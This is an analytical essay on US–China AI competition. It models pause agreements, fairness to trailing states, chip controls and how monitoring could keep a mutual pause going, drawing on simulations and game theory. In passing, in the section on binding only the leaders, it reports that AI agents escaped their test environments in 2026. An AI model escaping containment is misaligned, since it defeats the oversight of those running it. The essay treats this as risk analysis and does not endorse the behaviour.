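Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that closing a gap makes the race safer overall. The regression fits a single slope to both leaders and followers, so if a follower gains a step, its odds of choosing Unsafe fall, but the leader's odds rise by the same factor.

The experiment also differs greatly from a contest between states. The players started level, so gaps arose only from their own choices, and nobody began with a deficit like China's in compute. An unsafe choice could hurt only the person who made it, whereas an AI disaster could hurt both countries. Governments have advisers, more time and far more than £2 at stake. The players' tendency to copy unsafe moves seems the most likely finding to apply to states, because governments similarly justify their own programmes by pointing to a rival's. But copying is a response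 to what the rival does, and it could happen whatever the size of the gap.

### Two dangerous projects at once

The gap can affect risk even if neither side changes its behaviour. Gan simulates a leader and a follower six months behind, both moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader needs 18 months for this at full speed. In the simulation, the monthly chance of catastrophe rises with the AI's capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge grows. The follower gains safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed.

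Gan scales the danger so that a leader racing with no rival would have a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure Lifland and colleagues used as an illustration. The results below therefore describe a hypothetical scenario, and only the comparisons between them are informative.

| What the leader does while the follower races | Catastrophe, if the first arrival ends the danger | Of which from the follower's AI | Catastrophe, if it does not |
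|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 13 points | 99% |
| Pauses 12 months, moving research compute to safety | 29% | 10 points | 94% |
| Pauses 12 months, moving all compute to customers | 71% | 18 points | 96% |
| Limits research to 5% of compute, with 25% for safety | 41% | 31 points | 86% |
| Limits research to 0.85%, with 25% for safety | 67% | 64 points | 67% |
| Makes researchers use older models | 87% | 36 points | 97% |
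| Slows down to keep monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% | 47 points | 99% |

The follower catches up with the leader just as the 12-month pause ends. Risk still falls from 80% to 29%, because the two are level at the start of the period, when the AI is least dangerous. The leader restarts with an extra year of safety research and more compute, and regains its lead. Most of the benefit comes from the safety research. The simplest pause that Lifland and colleagues propose resembles the third row, where the risk is 71%.

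The last two policies cut the risk from the leader's own project from 75% to 68% and 65% respectively, so they would look sensible if there were no follower. But they slow the leader mainly towards the end, when capability is high, which lets the follower draw almost level. Two very dangerous projects then run side by side, one of them with much less safety knowledge. The older-models rule resembles Amodei's waiting period, and the risk ceiling resembles his safety tests at each capability threshold. Gan doesn't simulate Amodei's own rules, so these figures aren't a forecast of their effects, but they are a reason to schedule delays early.

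All the figures in the second column depend on the assumption that the danger from both projects ends when one country reaches the final level. Gan suggests that the winner might use its AI for some "defensive intervention" against the other project. The assumption is very strong, because it requires the winner to have the decisive power that Bessent expects and Bauschard doubts, and to use it successfully on a nuclear-armed rival.

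If the follower's project instead continues until it too reaches the final level, the leader's pause reduces the risk only from 99% to 94%. Even a 24-month pause by both countries leaves a 79% risk, compared with 7% under the first assumption. The row with the lowest risk is then the one where the leader moves so slowly that it barely keeps its lead. The follower has little to copy, so it also advances slowly and has more time to learn about safety.

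Better safety work by the follower makes a larger difference. If the follower learned about safety as fast as a leader working at full speed, the risk after a 12-month American pause would be 62% instead of 94%. If it kept its own slower programme but adopted half the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47%. So unless the winner can stop the other project, how carefully China develops AI matters more in this scenario than how many months behind it is.

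### Does the prize matter more than the gap?

A companion paper by Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies three identical companies, so the gap between them is always zero. They compete for a prize that is more likely to go to whoever arrives first. In the main case, a year's head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival to the prize by 2.5.

| Prize as a share of what the companies stand to gain | Compute spent on capabilities research | Risk of catastrophe |
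|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | 49% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 95% | 81% |

If arriving early did not help a rival win the prize, the risk would be 12%. It would be 49% if the contest were half as decisive and 81% if it were twice as decisive, about the same effect as changing the size of the prize. The risk among three exactly level rivals therefore depends heavily on how much they gain by getting ahead.

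The prize matters this much partly because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the companies would put half their compute into research. The companies also race because each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule that binds everyone if it is done first, but only 39% if it is done after making each company count all of the danger it adds. If the danger at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average across the two orders falls from 65% to 44%.

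Models of races between states support the same conclusion. In the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, only the ratio of gap to enmity matters, so halving the enmity reduces risk as much as doubling the gap. Stafford and colleagues find that greater enmity never makes a race safer, whereas a smaller gap can make it safer or more dangerous. A government trying to reduce the risk can therefore be more confident that lowering what each side expects to lose by coming second will help than that changing the gap will. By the same reasoning, telling the public that nothing else would matter if China won makes the race more dangerous, at least if Beijing believes something similar about America.

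The effect of closing a gap also depends on whether it can open again. Gan considers companies that publish every capability finding immediately, so that none can ever get ahead. Each company then bears the full danger added by its research but gains no advantage, and research falls from 50% of compute to 0.06%. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and states would share far less. A threshold pause would bring rivals level without preventing one from pulling ahead later. Once the limit lifted, each could again win by moving first, and the model by Armstrong and colleagues puts risk at its highest in that position.

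## Is a pause fairer if it lets other states catch up?

Even if closing the gap doesn't make AI development safer, it might make a pause fairer. One objection to limits on AI is the *entrenchment charge*, that they protect the leading states by stopping others from catching up. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology institute in Beijing, made this charge against the American proposals to slow down in September 2026, telling a Chinese state newspaper that the front-runners wanted to turn "short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers" (Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026)). David Sacks, a former White House AI official, made a domestic version of the complaint when he called the proposals regulatory capture, meaning that an industry obtains rules to suit itself.

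A mutual freeze is the easiest kind of pause to criticise as unfair, because it would hold every state at its current level and so formalise the American lead. A threshold pause seems to avoid this criticism, because states below the limit may keep advancing towards it. The prospect of catching up, which American officials fear, therefore makes a threshold pause attractive to all the other states.

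### The case for binding only the leaders

The argument that such a pause is fair has three premises: those who create most of the danger should bear the restraint, those who have gained most from AI can most easily bear the losses from stopping, and a limit does not shut others out if they may still advance up to it. Climate diplomacy relies on similar reasoning. Under the 1992 United Nations climate convention, countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities", and rich countries are expected to act first.

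The leaders are more responsible for some dangers than for others. For loss of control, the strongest models matter most, and the agents that escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026 were OpenAI's. For misuse, an attacker needs only a good enough model with weak safeguards, and Chinese companies supply many of those. According to Global Times, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in its spring 2026 report, more than American ones. A limit that bound only the leaders would not address misuse of such models.

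The comparison with climate also fails because past conduct matters less in AI. Rich countries' past emissions are still warming the planet, so those countries owe something for them however they behave now. In AI, most of the danger comes from the next system, so responsibility passes to whoever builds it. If China caught up, Chinese companies would have the same obligations as American ones under the first premise.

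The leading companies can afford some restraint. Anthropic was preparing to raise $100 billion in a share sale at a valuation of around $2 trillion, according to a Reuters report cited by Global Times. But Amodei predicts in his September essay that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a halt by rich companies would also delay those cures for patients in poor countries, who have gained much less from AI so far.

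### An equal rule, an equal burden or an equal result

People who call a limit fair may mean that everyone follows the same rule, that everyone gives up the same amount, or that everyone ends up in the same position. A threshold pause and a mutual freeze perform differently on each of these tests. In the earlier example, developers A, B and C are at 100, 85 and 60 on a capability scale. Suppose each would gain a point a month without a limit.

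| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 85 | 60 |
| After two years without a limit | 124 | 109 | 84 |
| After two years of a threshold pause | 100 | 100 | 84 |
| Progress lost to the threshold pause | 24 | 9 | 0 |
| After two years of a mutual freeze | 100 | 85 | 60 |
| Progress lost to the mutual freeze | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The threshold pause is an equal rule because the same limit of 100 applies to all three states. The freeze is an equal rule only if it is stated as "nobody advances". Stated as numbers, it sets a different limit for each state, and C's is the lowest.

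The freeze looks fairer if fairness means equal burdens, because each developer loses 24 points under it, whereas under the threshold pause A loses 24, B nine and C none. Anyone who thinks a threshold pause is fair must therefore use a different measure. There is good reason to, because the same 24 points are worth more to some countries than to others. C's country may be getting its first capable model, while A's country already has several. And for anyone who thinks responsibility and wealth should decide who bears the burden, A's larger loss is the purpose of the rule.

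Neither arrangement makes the states equal within two years. The threshold pause narrows the gap between A and C from 40 points to 16, and would take 40 months to close it, while the freeze leaves it at 40. Followers that rely on copying the leader would slow down once the leader stopped, so the real gaps would close more slowly than in the table.

Equal scores would not mean equal power either, because a limit on capability evens out how good each country's AI is but not how many copies each country can run. On Parrack's figures, the United States could run about nine times as many copies of an equally good model.

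### When followers reach the limit

B gains from a threshold pause only until it reaches 100. After that, the pause stops B as well as A, and B may resent a limit that A's government chose because A had already reached it. But the two are then level, so the limit doesn't lock in an advantage for either while it lasts. Once it lifts, the developer with more chips will probably pull ahead again.

The 2026 proposals complicate this because they would let a developer pass each threshold once it had proved its safeguards. Liu Dian of Fudan University told Global Times that established companies can absorb the cost of testing and audits but newcomers would struggle, so such rules would slow competitors more than the leaders. This entrenchment charge is harder to answer than a complaint about the ceiling, because a company that has studied its own model at 100 for two years is likely to be the first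 to show that 110 is safe. It could then move on while B, which reached 100 later, was still preparing for the test.

Leaders could reduce that advantage by sharing their safety methods and helping to pay for followers' tests. Gan's simulations suggest that the risk of catastrophe could halve if the follower adopted half the leader's safety progress. The United States would therefore have its own reason to share, though some safety methods may also reveal how to build stronger models.

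### Chip controls during a pause

Allowing a state to catch up does little to help it if it can't buy the chips. In September Amodei argued for keeping the controls on advanced chips and acting more firmly against distillation. He wrote that these measures, if done well, would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026)). In November he described the third step of his plan as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

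Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the same newspaper that Amodei was contradicting himself by admitting that pacing AI development worldwide requires China's cooperation while also wanting to hold China back. The two aims are logically compatible, since states often negotiate with rivals they are trying to outdo. But nobody can defend such a plan as fair for letting trailing states catch up, because it aims to prevent that.

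Whether the controls would succeed depends on how much the leader slows down. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, Gan's formula implies that if the leader halts completely, security measures that halve diffusion would delay the follower by only about three months. Chip controls that halve the growth of the follower's research capacity would delay it by even less.

If the leader only slows down, the same measures can stop the follower from gaining at all. With diffusion halved, the leader could slow to 60% of its old pace and keep the gap at its present size. At 80% of the old pace, the gap would eventually grow from six months of progress to nine, whereas without the security measures it would shrink to about four and a half. A mild slowdown and a successful crackdown on distillation could therefore leave China further behind than it is today. These figures come from Gan's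 main case, in which 80% of Chinese progress depends on diffusion. The effect would be smaller if Chinese developers rely more on their own research.

The Cairo Review traces the chip controls to the broader idea that limiting compute could prevent anyone from misusing advanced AI. It says American policymakers narrowed this idea into an effort to slow China, with sweeping controls from October 2022, and so blocked progress towards a shared safety regime. It also argues that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with few or no links to the military, but China's military already buys commercial models, which weakens this argument.

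Amodei defends the controls by arguing that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. If he is right, treating China unequally may be justified. But this defence depends on ranking security above fairness between states, and people who accept it should not expect Beijing to see the resulting pause as a concession.

### Has the leader earned its place?

A leading state may also object that it owes its rivals nothing, because it earned its lead by doing better work. In its May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic credits the American lead to exceptionally innovative companies in democratic nations. It argues that the remaining task is largely to avoid squandering that advantage, by choosing not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

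American companies produced the largest advances, and some of China's progress apparently came from distilling their models without permission. But while earning a lead entitles a company to the profits from it, it doesn't obviously entitle the company to expose other people to the risks of going further. A threshold pause also takes away nothing the leader has built, since A keeps its model at 100 and can go on selling it.

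The leading states also didn't do everything themselves. China's president, Xi Jinping, has said that AI "encapsulates humanity's collective wisdom". This is partly rhetoric, but companies do train their models on text from people all over the world, and every developer uses research published by others. A state also has a weaker claim to have earned whatever part of its lead comes from denying rivals chips.

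### What China has said about restraint

Xi set out the official position at an AI conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he says AI should stay under human control at all times and calls for better measures to prevent the loss of that control. He also opposes overstretching the idea of national security and putting one country's security above that of others, which reads most naturally as a criticism of American export controls.

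Xi's speech is best known for its warning against "new historical injustice in AI". DW gave the phrase in the plural, and mtslive mentions it among the difficulties of a treaty with China on pacing. The phrase ends a sentence about helping the Global South (broadly, developing countries) build its own capacity and overcome the digital divide. So Xi meant the injustice of some countries having AI while others went without. He did not mention a pause, a limit on training or a right to build frontier systems.

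That leaves room for China to accept or reject a limit. PBS reported that an analyst at the conference took the speech to mean that China would not let America monopolise the technology, a position that would be hard to reconcile with a mutual freeze. In July 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had asked for AI governance that ensures "common interests, common rights and common responsibilities". One limit for everybody would suit this wording better than a freeze with a lower limit for China. But the ministry асked for common responsibilities, not differentiated ones, so its wording does not support the view that only the leaders should hold back.

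The ministry was less specific about the pacing proposals. Asked about Amodei's essay on 14 September, its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI and warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition". Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, do not report Guo either offering or refusing to slow down.

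State media were harsher. A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" against China, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Three days later the newspaper extended the charge to Americans who oppose any slowdown, such as Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Chinese experts interviewed for Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026) said both camps want to contain China and preserve American dominance. Others were more constructive, telling Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, that major AI powers should take responsibility for the industry's development and that no winner could escape the risks.

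A state newspaper chose these experts, so their comments are better evidence of what Beijing wants foreigners to hear than of what Chinese specialists think. They also complained about chip controls, distillation and the cost of compliance, not about a threshold pause. The Americans they were answering had not offered to stop at a fixed level while China caught up, so the reaction to the 2026 proposals is weak evidence of how China would respond to such an offer.

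Some prominent Chinese figures favour restraint. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists several, including Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who has warned the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. Yi also signed the 2023 call to pause training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. No Chinese company was then close to that limit, so it would not have held any of them back, and his signature doesn't show that Chinese scientists would support a limit their own companies had reached.

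China's position may also change as the gap does. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that the balance between control and growth in Chinese policy has shifted in cycles since 2017, as China's view of its own technological and economic strength changed. If its position does change, what Beijing says while it is behind is an uncertain guide to what it would accept once it had caught up. Whether it would then keep an agreement is a separate question.

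### Access to AI and the right to train it

A developing country can want access to AI's benefits, meaning models that its people can afford, use and adapt, or it can want the right to train systems as powerful as anyone's. A threshold pause preserves the right to train up to the limit, but most countries cannot use it. China, which is a few months behind the frontier, would gain most. A country in Africa or South Asia with no developer near the frontier would gain almost nothing. Even France and the United Arab Emirates, which once had models as good as China's best, have since fallen behind.

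Statements on behalf of developing countries are mainly about access. The UN secretary-general said in July 2026 that every country should be able to shape AI to its own needs, with its own skills, data and languages. He said more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported network to build this capacity, and that he planned to recommend a Global Fund for AI. China proposed a resolution on capacity building, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus. In its 2025 action plan, which appears in Digital Watch's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, China supports data centres and computing power, and promises to help the Global South develop AI suited to national conditions.

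This calls for more than a subscription to a foreign chatbot. Adapting a model to a local language takes data, trained staff and chips, though far less than training a frontier system does. Supporting this work does not commit a government to a view on whether anyone should pause. China's foreign ministry describes a 2025 statement on AI by the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, India, South Africa and China itself, as a unified message from the Global South. But China's interests differ from those of countries that have no frontier developer to protect.

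Developing countries are still being offered little help. Xi promised them 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years. If about 130 countries shared these equally, each would get roughly eight a year. A mutual freeze in which the leading states also paid for data centres and cheap access could do more for Kenya or Bangladesh than a threshold pause that only allowed them to catch up.

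A threshold pause could still help such countries indirectly. If Chinese companies kept releasing their models' weights as they approached the limit, the best downloadable model would come closer to the best model overall. Developers have already built more than 113,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen series, according to Global Times. However, this depends on Chinese companies continuing to release their strongest models, and Anthropic thinks they have begun to withhold them.

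That dependence is also the best argument for caring about the right to train. A country can lose access when a foreign company or government changes its policy. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by entities based in China or other restricted regions, wherever in the world those companies were, as Chhabra told the Senate. A country that could train its own models would be less exposed to such decisions. For most countries, the right would be useful only if they could pool money and chips with others.

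China could face the entrenchment charge itself if it reached the frontier. At *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), a reporter asked about comments that China was "pulling up the ladder" on other developing countries. Mao replied that China had long been building ladders for others. The exchange was about development in general, but once China reached the AI frontier, it would have the same interest as the United States in who else got there.

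### People who bear the risk

A pause can be fairer to states without being fairer to people. Nearly four fifths of the world's population live outside the United States and China and had no say in how either country builds AI, yet a disaster could affect them as easily as anyone. If a pause lets more states build dangerous systems, these people face more projects that could go wrong. Adding competitors also raises the risk in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

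The harm from letting other states catch up depends on where the limit is. Letting several states reach GPT-4's level would have done little harm, since Amodei is probably right that the models of 2023 were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. A limit at today's frontier would let followers build systems as capable of cyberattacks as Mythos Preview. The fairness argument was therefore stronger for the limit in the 2023 letter than it would be for one at today's frontier.

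People in other countries might prefer two or three powerful states to one, because a single state with far better AI than anyone else could use it against them unopposed. This reasonable fear counts against a freeze that preserves a large lead. But addressing it doesn't require every state to reach the frontier, and each additional state that does adds less to the balance of power while still adding a project that might fail. Setting the capability limit below the current frontier would ease the conflict between fairness and safety, but the leaders would have to retire models they already sell.

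## Does a smaller gap make an agreement easier to keep?

A trailing state may be more willing to sign a pause it thinks is fair, but both sides then have to keep the agreement for years. Each must keep expecting to gain more from the deal than from cheating, and must trust that it would catch the other's cheating in time. A smaller gap probably makes terms easier to agree on, but it also makes them harder to enforce, because a state with little or no lead has less time to react when its rival secretly moves ahead.

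### Reasons to expect near-equals to cooperate

A mutual freeze today would leave China second for as long as it lasted, and Beijing has little reason to sign one if it expects to catch up. The Soviet Union entered the SALT talks on nuclear missiles as it was drawing level with the United States. In late summer 2026 China's state broadcaster set out two principles for talking to Washington about AI, which many observers took as Beijing's conditions. As *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) describes them, the two sides should separate genuine security threats from mere technological competition, and the United States should first prove that any rules work equally well against its own companies. A freeze could meet the second condition because it would stop American companies too, but it might fail the first if Beijing saw it as a way to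 preserve the American lead.

A trailing state might also want a pause more than the leader does. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue, the supporter of a joint pause argues that China has the stronger incentive to stop because it is losing the race. That is true if Beijing expects to stay behind, but if it expects to catch up within a year or two, a pause would take away that chance. China's willingness to sign therefore depends more on how Beijing expects the gap to change than on its current size.

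Near-equals may also find restraint easier because neither expects to win outright. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to the United States and China.

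In the cooperative equilibrium, the follower develops at full speed as long as it is behind. If the leader is not too far ahead of safety knowledge, it slows down until the follower catches up, and both then advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. In one example, where the leader starts slightly ahead, racing at once is worth 0.345 times its initial rate of profit. Waiting is worth about 0.370 if both firms slow down once they are level, but only 0.340 if the follower keeps racing. Joint restraint therefore begins at parity in this model, but the leader will wait for parity only if it trusts the follower to slow down too. The model may understate the danger of catching up, because it assumes that only the most advanced system is dangerous.

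Another argument is that states cheat less on terms they accept as fair, which is plausible but hard to test. Scott Barrett, whose work on environmental treaties Gan cites, argues that some treaties last because their terms make it in each state's interest to join and comply. Fair terms could still help, since a state that gets more out of a deal has more to lose by wrecking it.

### Why catching up can break a deal

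Robert Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a shift in power can cause a war even when both sides would prefer a bargain. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and a war would do 5 worth of damage to each. The leader has a 70% chance of winning a war today, so fighting now is worth 65 to it. Once the follower had caught up, each would have a 50% chance of winning. The follower could then get 45 by fighting, so it would leave the leader no more than 55. Both would do better than fighting now if the follower promised to take only 30 later and kept its promise, but nothing would force it to do so once it had caught up. The leader therefore does better by fighting now than by waiting.

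If the leader's odds were going to fall only from 70% to 65%, the follower could later get 30 by fighting, which would leave up to 70 for the leader, so the two could find a bargain. In Powell's argument, the danger comes from a large shift in power, whether or not it ends in equality.

A threshold pause builds such a shift into the agreement, because the leader stands still and can roughly estimate when its rival will catch up. The leader could prevent this without a war by resuming training or sabotaging the rival's data centres. Lifland and colleagues say that a United States pacing its development alone could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. That is sensible for one country acting alone, but under a treaty the same response would end the deal just as the trailing state drew level. A trailing state that foresaw this would have less reason to comply in the meantime.

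Statistical studies of war give this worry some support. *Dangerous Dyads* (1992), Stuart Bremer's study of pairs of states from 1816 to 1965, found that war was more likely where neither state was overwhelmingly stronger, although sharing a border mattered more. *The War Ledger* (1980), by A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler, found that the strongest powers fought each other only when one was overtaking another, and then only about half the time. Bremer's result suggests that near-equality itself raises the risk of war, while Organski and Kugler's suggests that the risk comes from overtaking, which a limit that binds everyone would prevent for as long as it held. But Organski and Kugler's result rests on a handful of wars, and neither study examined whether rivals keep agreements.

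Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a state's security. Inspectors who count the chips in a data centre also learn where it is and perhaps how to disable it. Auditors who read training code may pass the methods to their own government. A smaller gap would ease the worry about losing methods, because the leader would have fewer secrets to lose, but not the worry about exposing data centres to attack.

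### Gan's agreement game

An agreement is valuable mainly because it allows a longer pause. In Gan's simulations, a 12-month pause reduces the risk of catastrophe to 27% if both countries stop and 29% if only the leader does. A leader that pauses alone for more than 12 months loses first place, but a joint pause can continue, and one lasting 36 months reduces the risk to 2.3%. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both projects, and that both countries comply throughout.

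To find out how long two governments would comply, Gan turns the agreement into a game. It is a mutual freeze on capability research, while safety research continues. At a review date, each decides whether to keep pausing or secretly advance. The outcomes have these values before the cost of monitoring:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 for each | leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
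| Leader advances | leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 for each |

Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full control over what follows is worth another 4. The countries expect to share control equally unless one advances and the other does not respond. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. Each country gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 if both keep the deal, while a country that advances without a response gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. Without monitoring, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma in which each does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both advance and get 1.0 each.

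Monitoring can change that if it reveals cheating within the *response window*, the time a state has to detect and answer a secret advance before it becomes decisive. For a secret advance by the follower, the window is the time it needs to catch up with the frozen leader, less any time the leader needs to restart. If inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month and the window is *w* months, the rest follows in four steps:

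1. The inspectors catch a cheater in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). Its rival then restarts, and the cheater gets only 1.0, the value of an open race.
2. Cheating doesn't pay if that gamble is worth no more than the 2.5 from complying. This requires *m* to be at least 0.383/*w*, where 0.383 is ln(2.2/1.5), the log of the gain from breaking out divided by the gain from cooperating.
3. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing, so *m* can be at most 0.0556.
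4. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

The window starts at 12 months and shrinks during the pause. Both countries' capabilities stay where they are, but their compute keeps growing, so a secret programme that starts later advances faster.

| Month of the pause | Follower's window, in months | Monitoring needed to deter it | Value of cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
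|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than either country gains from the deal, so both would rather race. This could happen even if their models have not changed since they signed.

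The standard of deterrence here is low. At the start of the pause, the cheapest sufficient monitoring has only a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time. That makes cheating unprofitable on average, but about two in three attempts would succeed. Limiting a rival's chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which would cost more than three times what either country would pay. Real governments might well insist on something closer to that 10% limit.

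### How equality shortens the deal

Rivals can become more alike in several ways, some of which affect the agreement differently from others. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time in the game.

| Case | Shortest window at the start, in months | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 12.0 | month 18.9 |
| Follower's own research runs at 27% of the leader's speed instead of 13% | 9.1 | month 8.0 |
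| Follower's own research runs at 42% | 7.6 | month 2.5 |
| Follower has the leader's compute but is six months behind | 4.4 | never starts |
| Equal compute and capability, six-month sprint decisive | 6.0 | never starts |
| Equal compute and capability, 12-month sprint decisive | 12.0 | month 12.4 |
| Equal compute and capability, 18-month sprint decisive | 18.0 | month 22.8 |
| Leader expects 45% of control in a race | 12.0 | month 25.7 |
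| Leader expects 55% | 12.0 | month 10.8 |
| Leader expects 60% | 12.0 | month 2.9 |

An agreement is much harder to police when the follower has nearly as much compute as the leader. A follower that is six months behind but has equal compute catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would accept that much, so the agreement never starts. A larger lead in capability can make up for a smaller lead in compute. When the follower relies entirely on its own research, an agreement can start only if the follower is at least 11.6 months behind with equal compute, 7.3 months behind with half the leader's compute, or 4.9 months behind with a quarter.

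If the two are equally capable, there is no window under the definition used so far, because a cheater is ahead from the first day. Gan therefore asks how far ahead a cheater must get to win. In the 12-month case, a breakout becomes decisive once the secret programme has made as much progress as a full-speed programme would make in the first 12 months of the pause. This brings back the argument that near-equals cooperate because neither can win outright. A deal between equals lasts longer than the one in the main example if winning takes 18 months of such progress, but no deal is possible if six months are enough.

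In Gan's model, an agreement lasts longer when the two sides have equal stakes. If the leader expects to win 55% of control in an open race, the follower gets less from cooperating and is more tempted to break out, so cooperation ends at month 10.8 instead of 18.9. A lead gives the leader time to respond, but it may also leave the follower with less reason to comply. The model doesn't connect these two effects, so it can't show which would be stronger for a given lead.

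The better estimates of China's research speed make the prospects for cooperation worse, because the faster China's own research is, the less warning the United States gets. With a tenfold gap in compute, the follower's own research runs at about 32% of the leader's speed. That lies between the second and third rows and suggests that cooperation would end after roughly half a year. At Parrack's figure of 53%, it would end sooner or might never start.

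The game also does not cover a threshold pause. With a 12-month catch-up time, the follower would reach the limit at month 12. Suppose the payoffs stayed the same and progress worth 12 months at the starting speed would be decisive. By month 12, compute growth would let the leader make that progress secretly in 7.0 months, barely more than the 6.89 months needed for cooperation to hold. Cooperation would end at month 12.4, less than two weeks after the follower caught up, because the leader's secret sprint would then take too little time.

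### What would make it last longer

In the game, cheaper monitoring helps more than any other remedy. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, after which too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a breakout to succeed. If it costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. Lower costs matter even more between near-equals. Halving them would allow a deal with the follower that has as much compute as the leader, because the window it needs falls to 3.45 months. By Gan's formula, that deal would last only about five months, but at the original cost there would be no deal at all.

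Cooperation also lasts longer if the leader can restart its programme quickly after discovering a breach. It ends at month 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and at month 10.9 if it takes two. Slower compute growth would also help, since cooperation would end earlier, at month 10.9, if compute doubled every three months instead of every six. This suggests limiting new chips during a pause as well as training runs, though the trailing state would have reason to object if the limit preserved the leader's larger stock.

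An agreement can also require both countries to do the same amount of safety research. In Gan's simulations, this reduces the risk remaining after a 36-month joint pause by 32%. Applying the same reduction to the 10% risk in the game raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. That makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so a window of 5.44 months is enough and cooperation lasts until month 25.5, even though the follower's speed doesn't change. Unlike a larger lead, matched safety research extends the agreement without leaving one side further behind. The agreement still lasts longer as long as verifying the research doesn't raise the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

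All these dates depend on numbers that Gan chose. No evidence establishes how much governments would give up for survival or control, and the model excludes false alarms. It also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the security risks that concern Coe and Vaynman. The dates also depend on the definition of a decisive breakout. In Gan's simulation of a three-year pause, the leader was overtaken but still finished first. A breakout is therefore worth the risk only if the follower can use a temporary lead, for instance to attack.

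Using the larger risks from Gan's simulations changes the result again. At first, an open race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. Safety research during the pause makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation is possible from then until month 10.4. If the danger at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the threat is credible from the start, but cooperation has so little benefit that it ends almost at once. These results therefore support the direction of each effect better than any specific date.

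### How late detection can come

Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion about monitoring in a different way. In this version of their model, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay, when the rival deploys its system. Two firms start out level, each advancing as fast as safety knowledge grows. If one secretly switches to full speed, it gains ground throughout the delay. The other then switches to full speed too, but it never catches up because both now move equally fast.

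Whether restraint lasts depends on how dangerous a race would be. A numerical case illustrates this, using the profit parameters from the waiting example. It assumes that safety advances at half the full development speed and that the disaster rate is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability.

| Disaster rate during a race | Longest delay that still allows restraint |
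|---|---|
| below 0.5 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | any |

If racing isn't very dangerous, even quick detection can't stop it. If it is dangerous enough, firms hold back even if they would learn of cheating late, because a cheater would be likely to destroy its own profits. At levels of danger in between, whether they hold back depends on how quickly they would detect cheating. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding outside evaluators in companies, as Amodei's plan does, so that rivals learn about internal models before their release. Coe and Vaynman's objection would apply to the same access between states.

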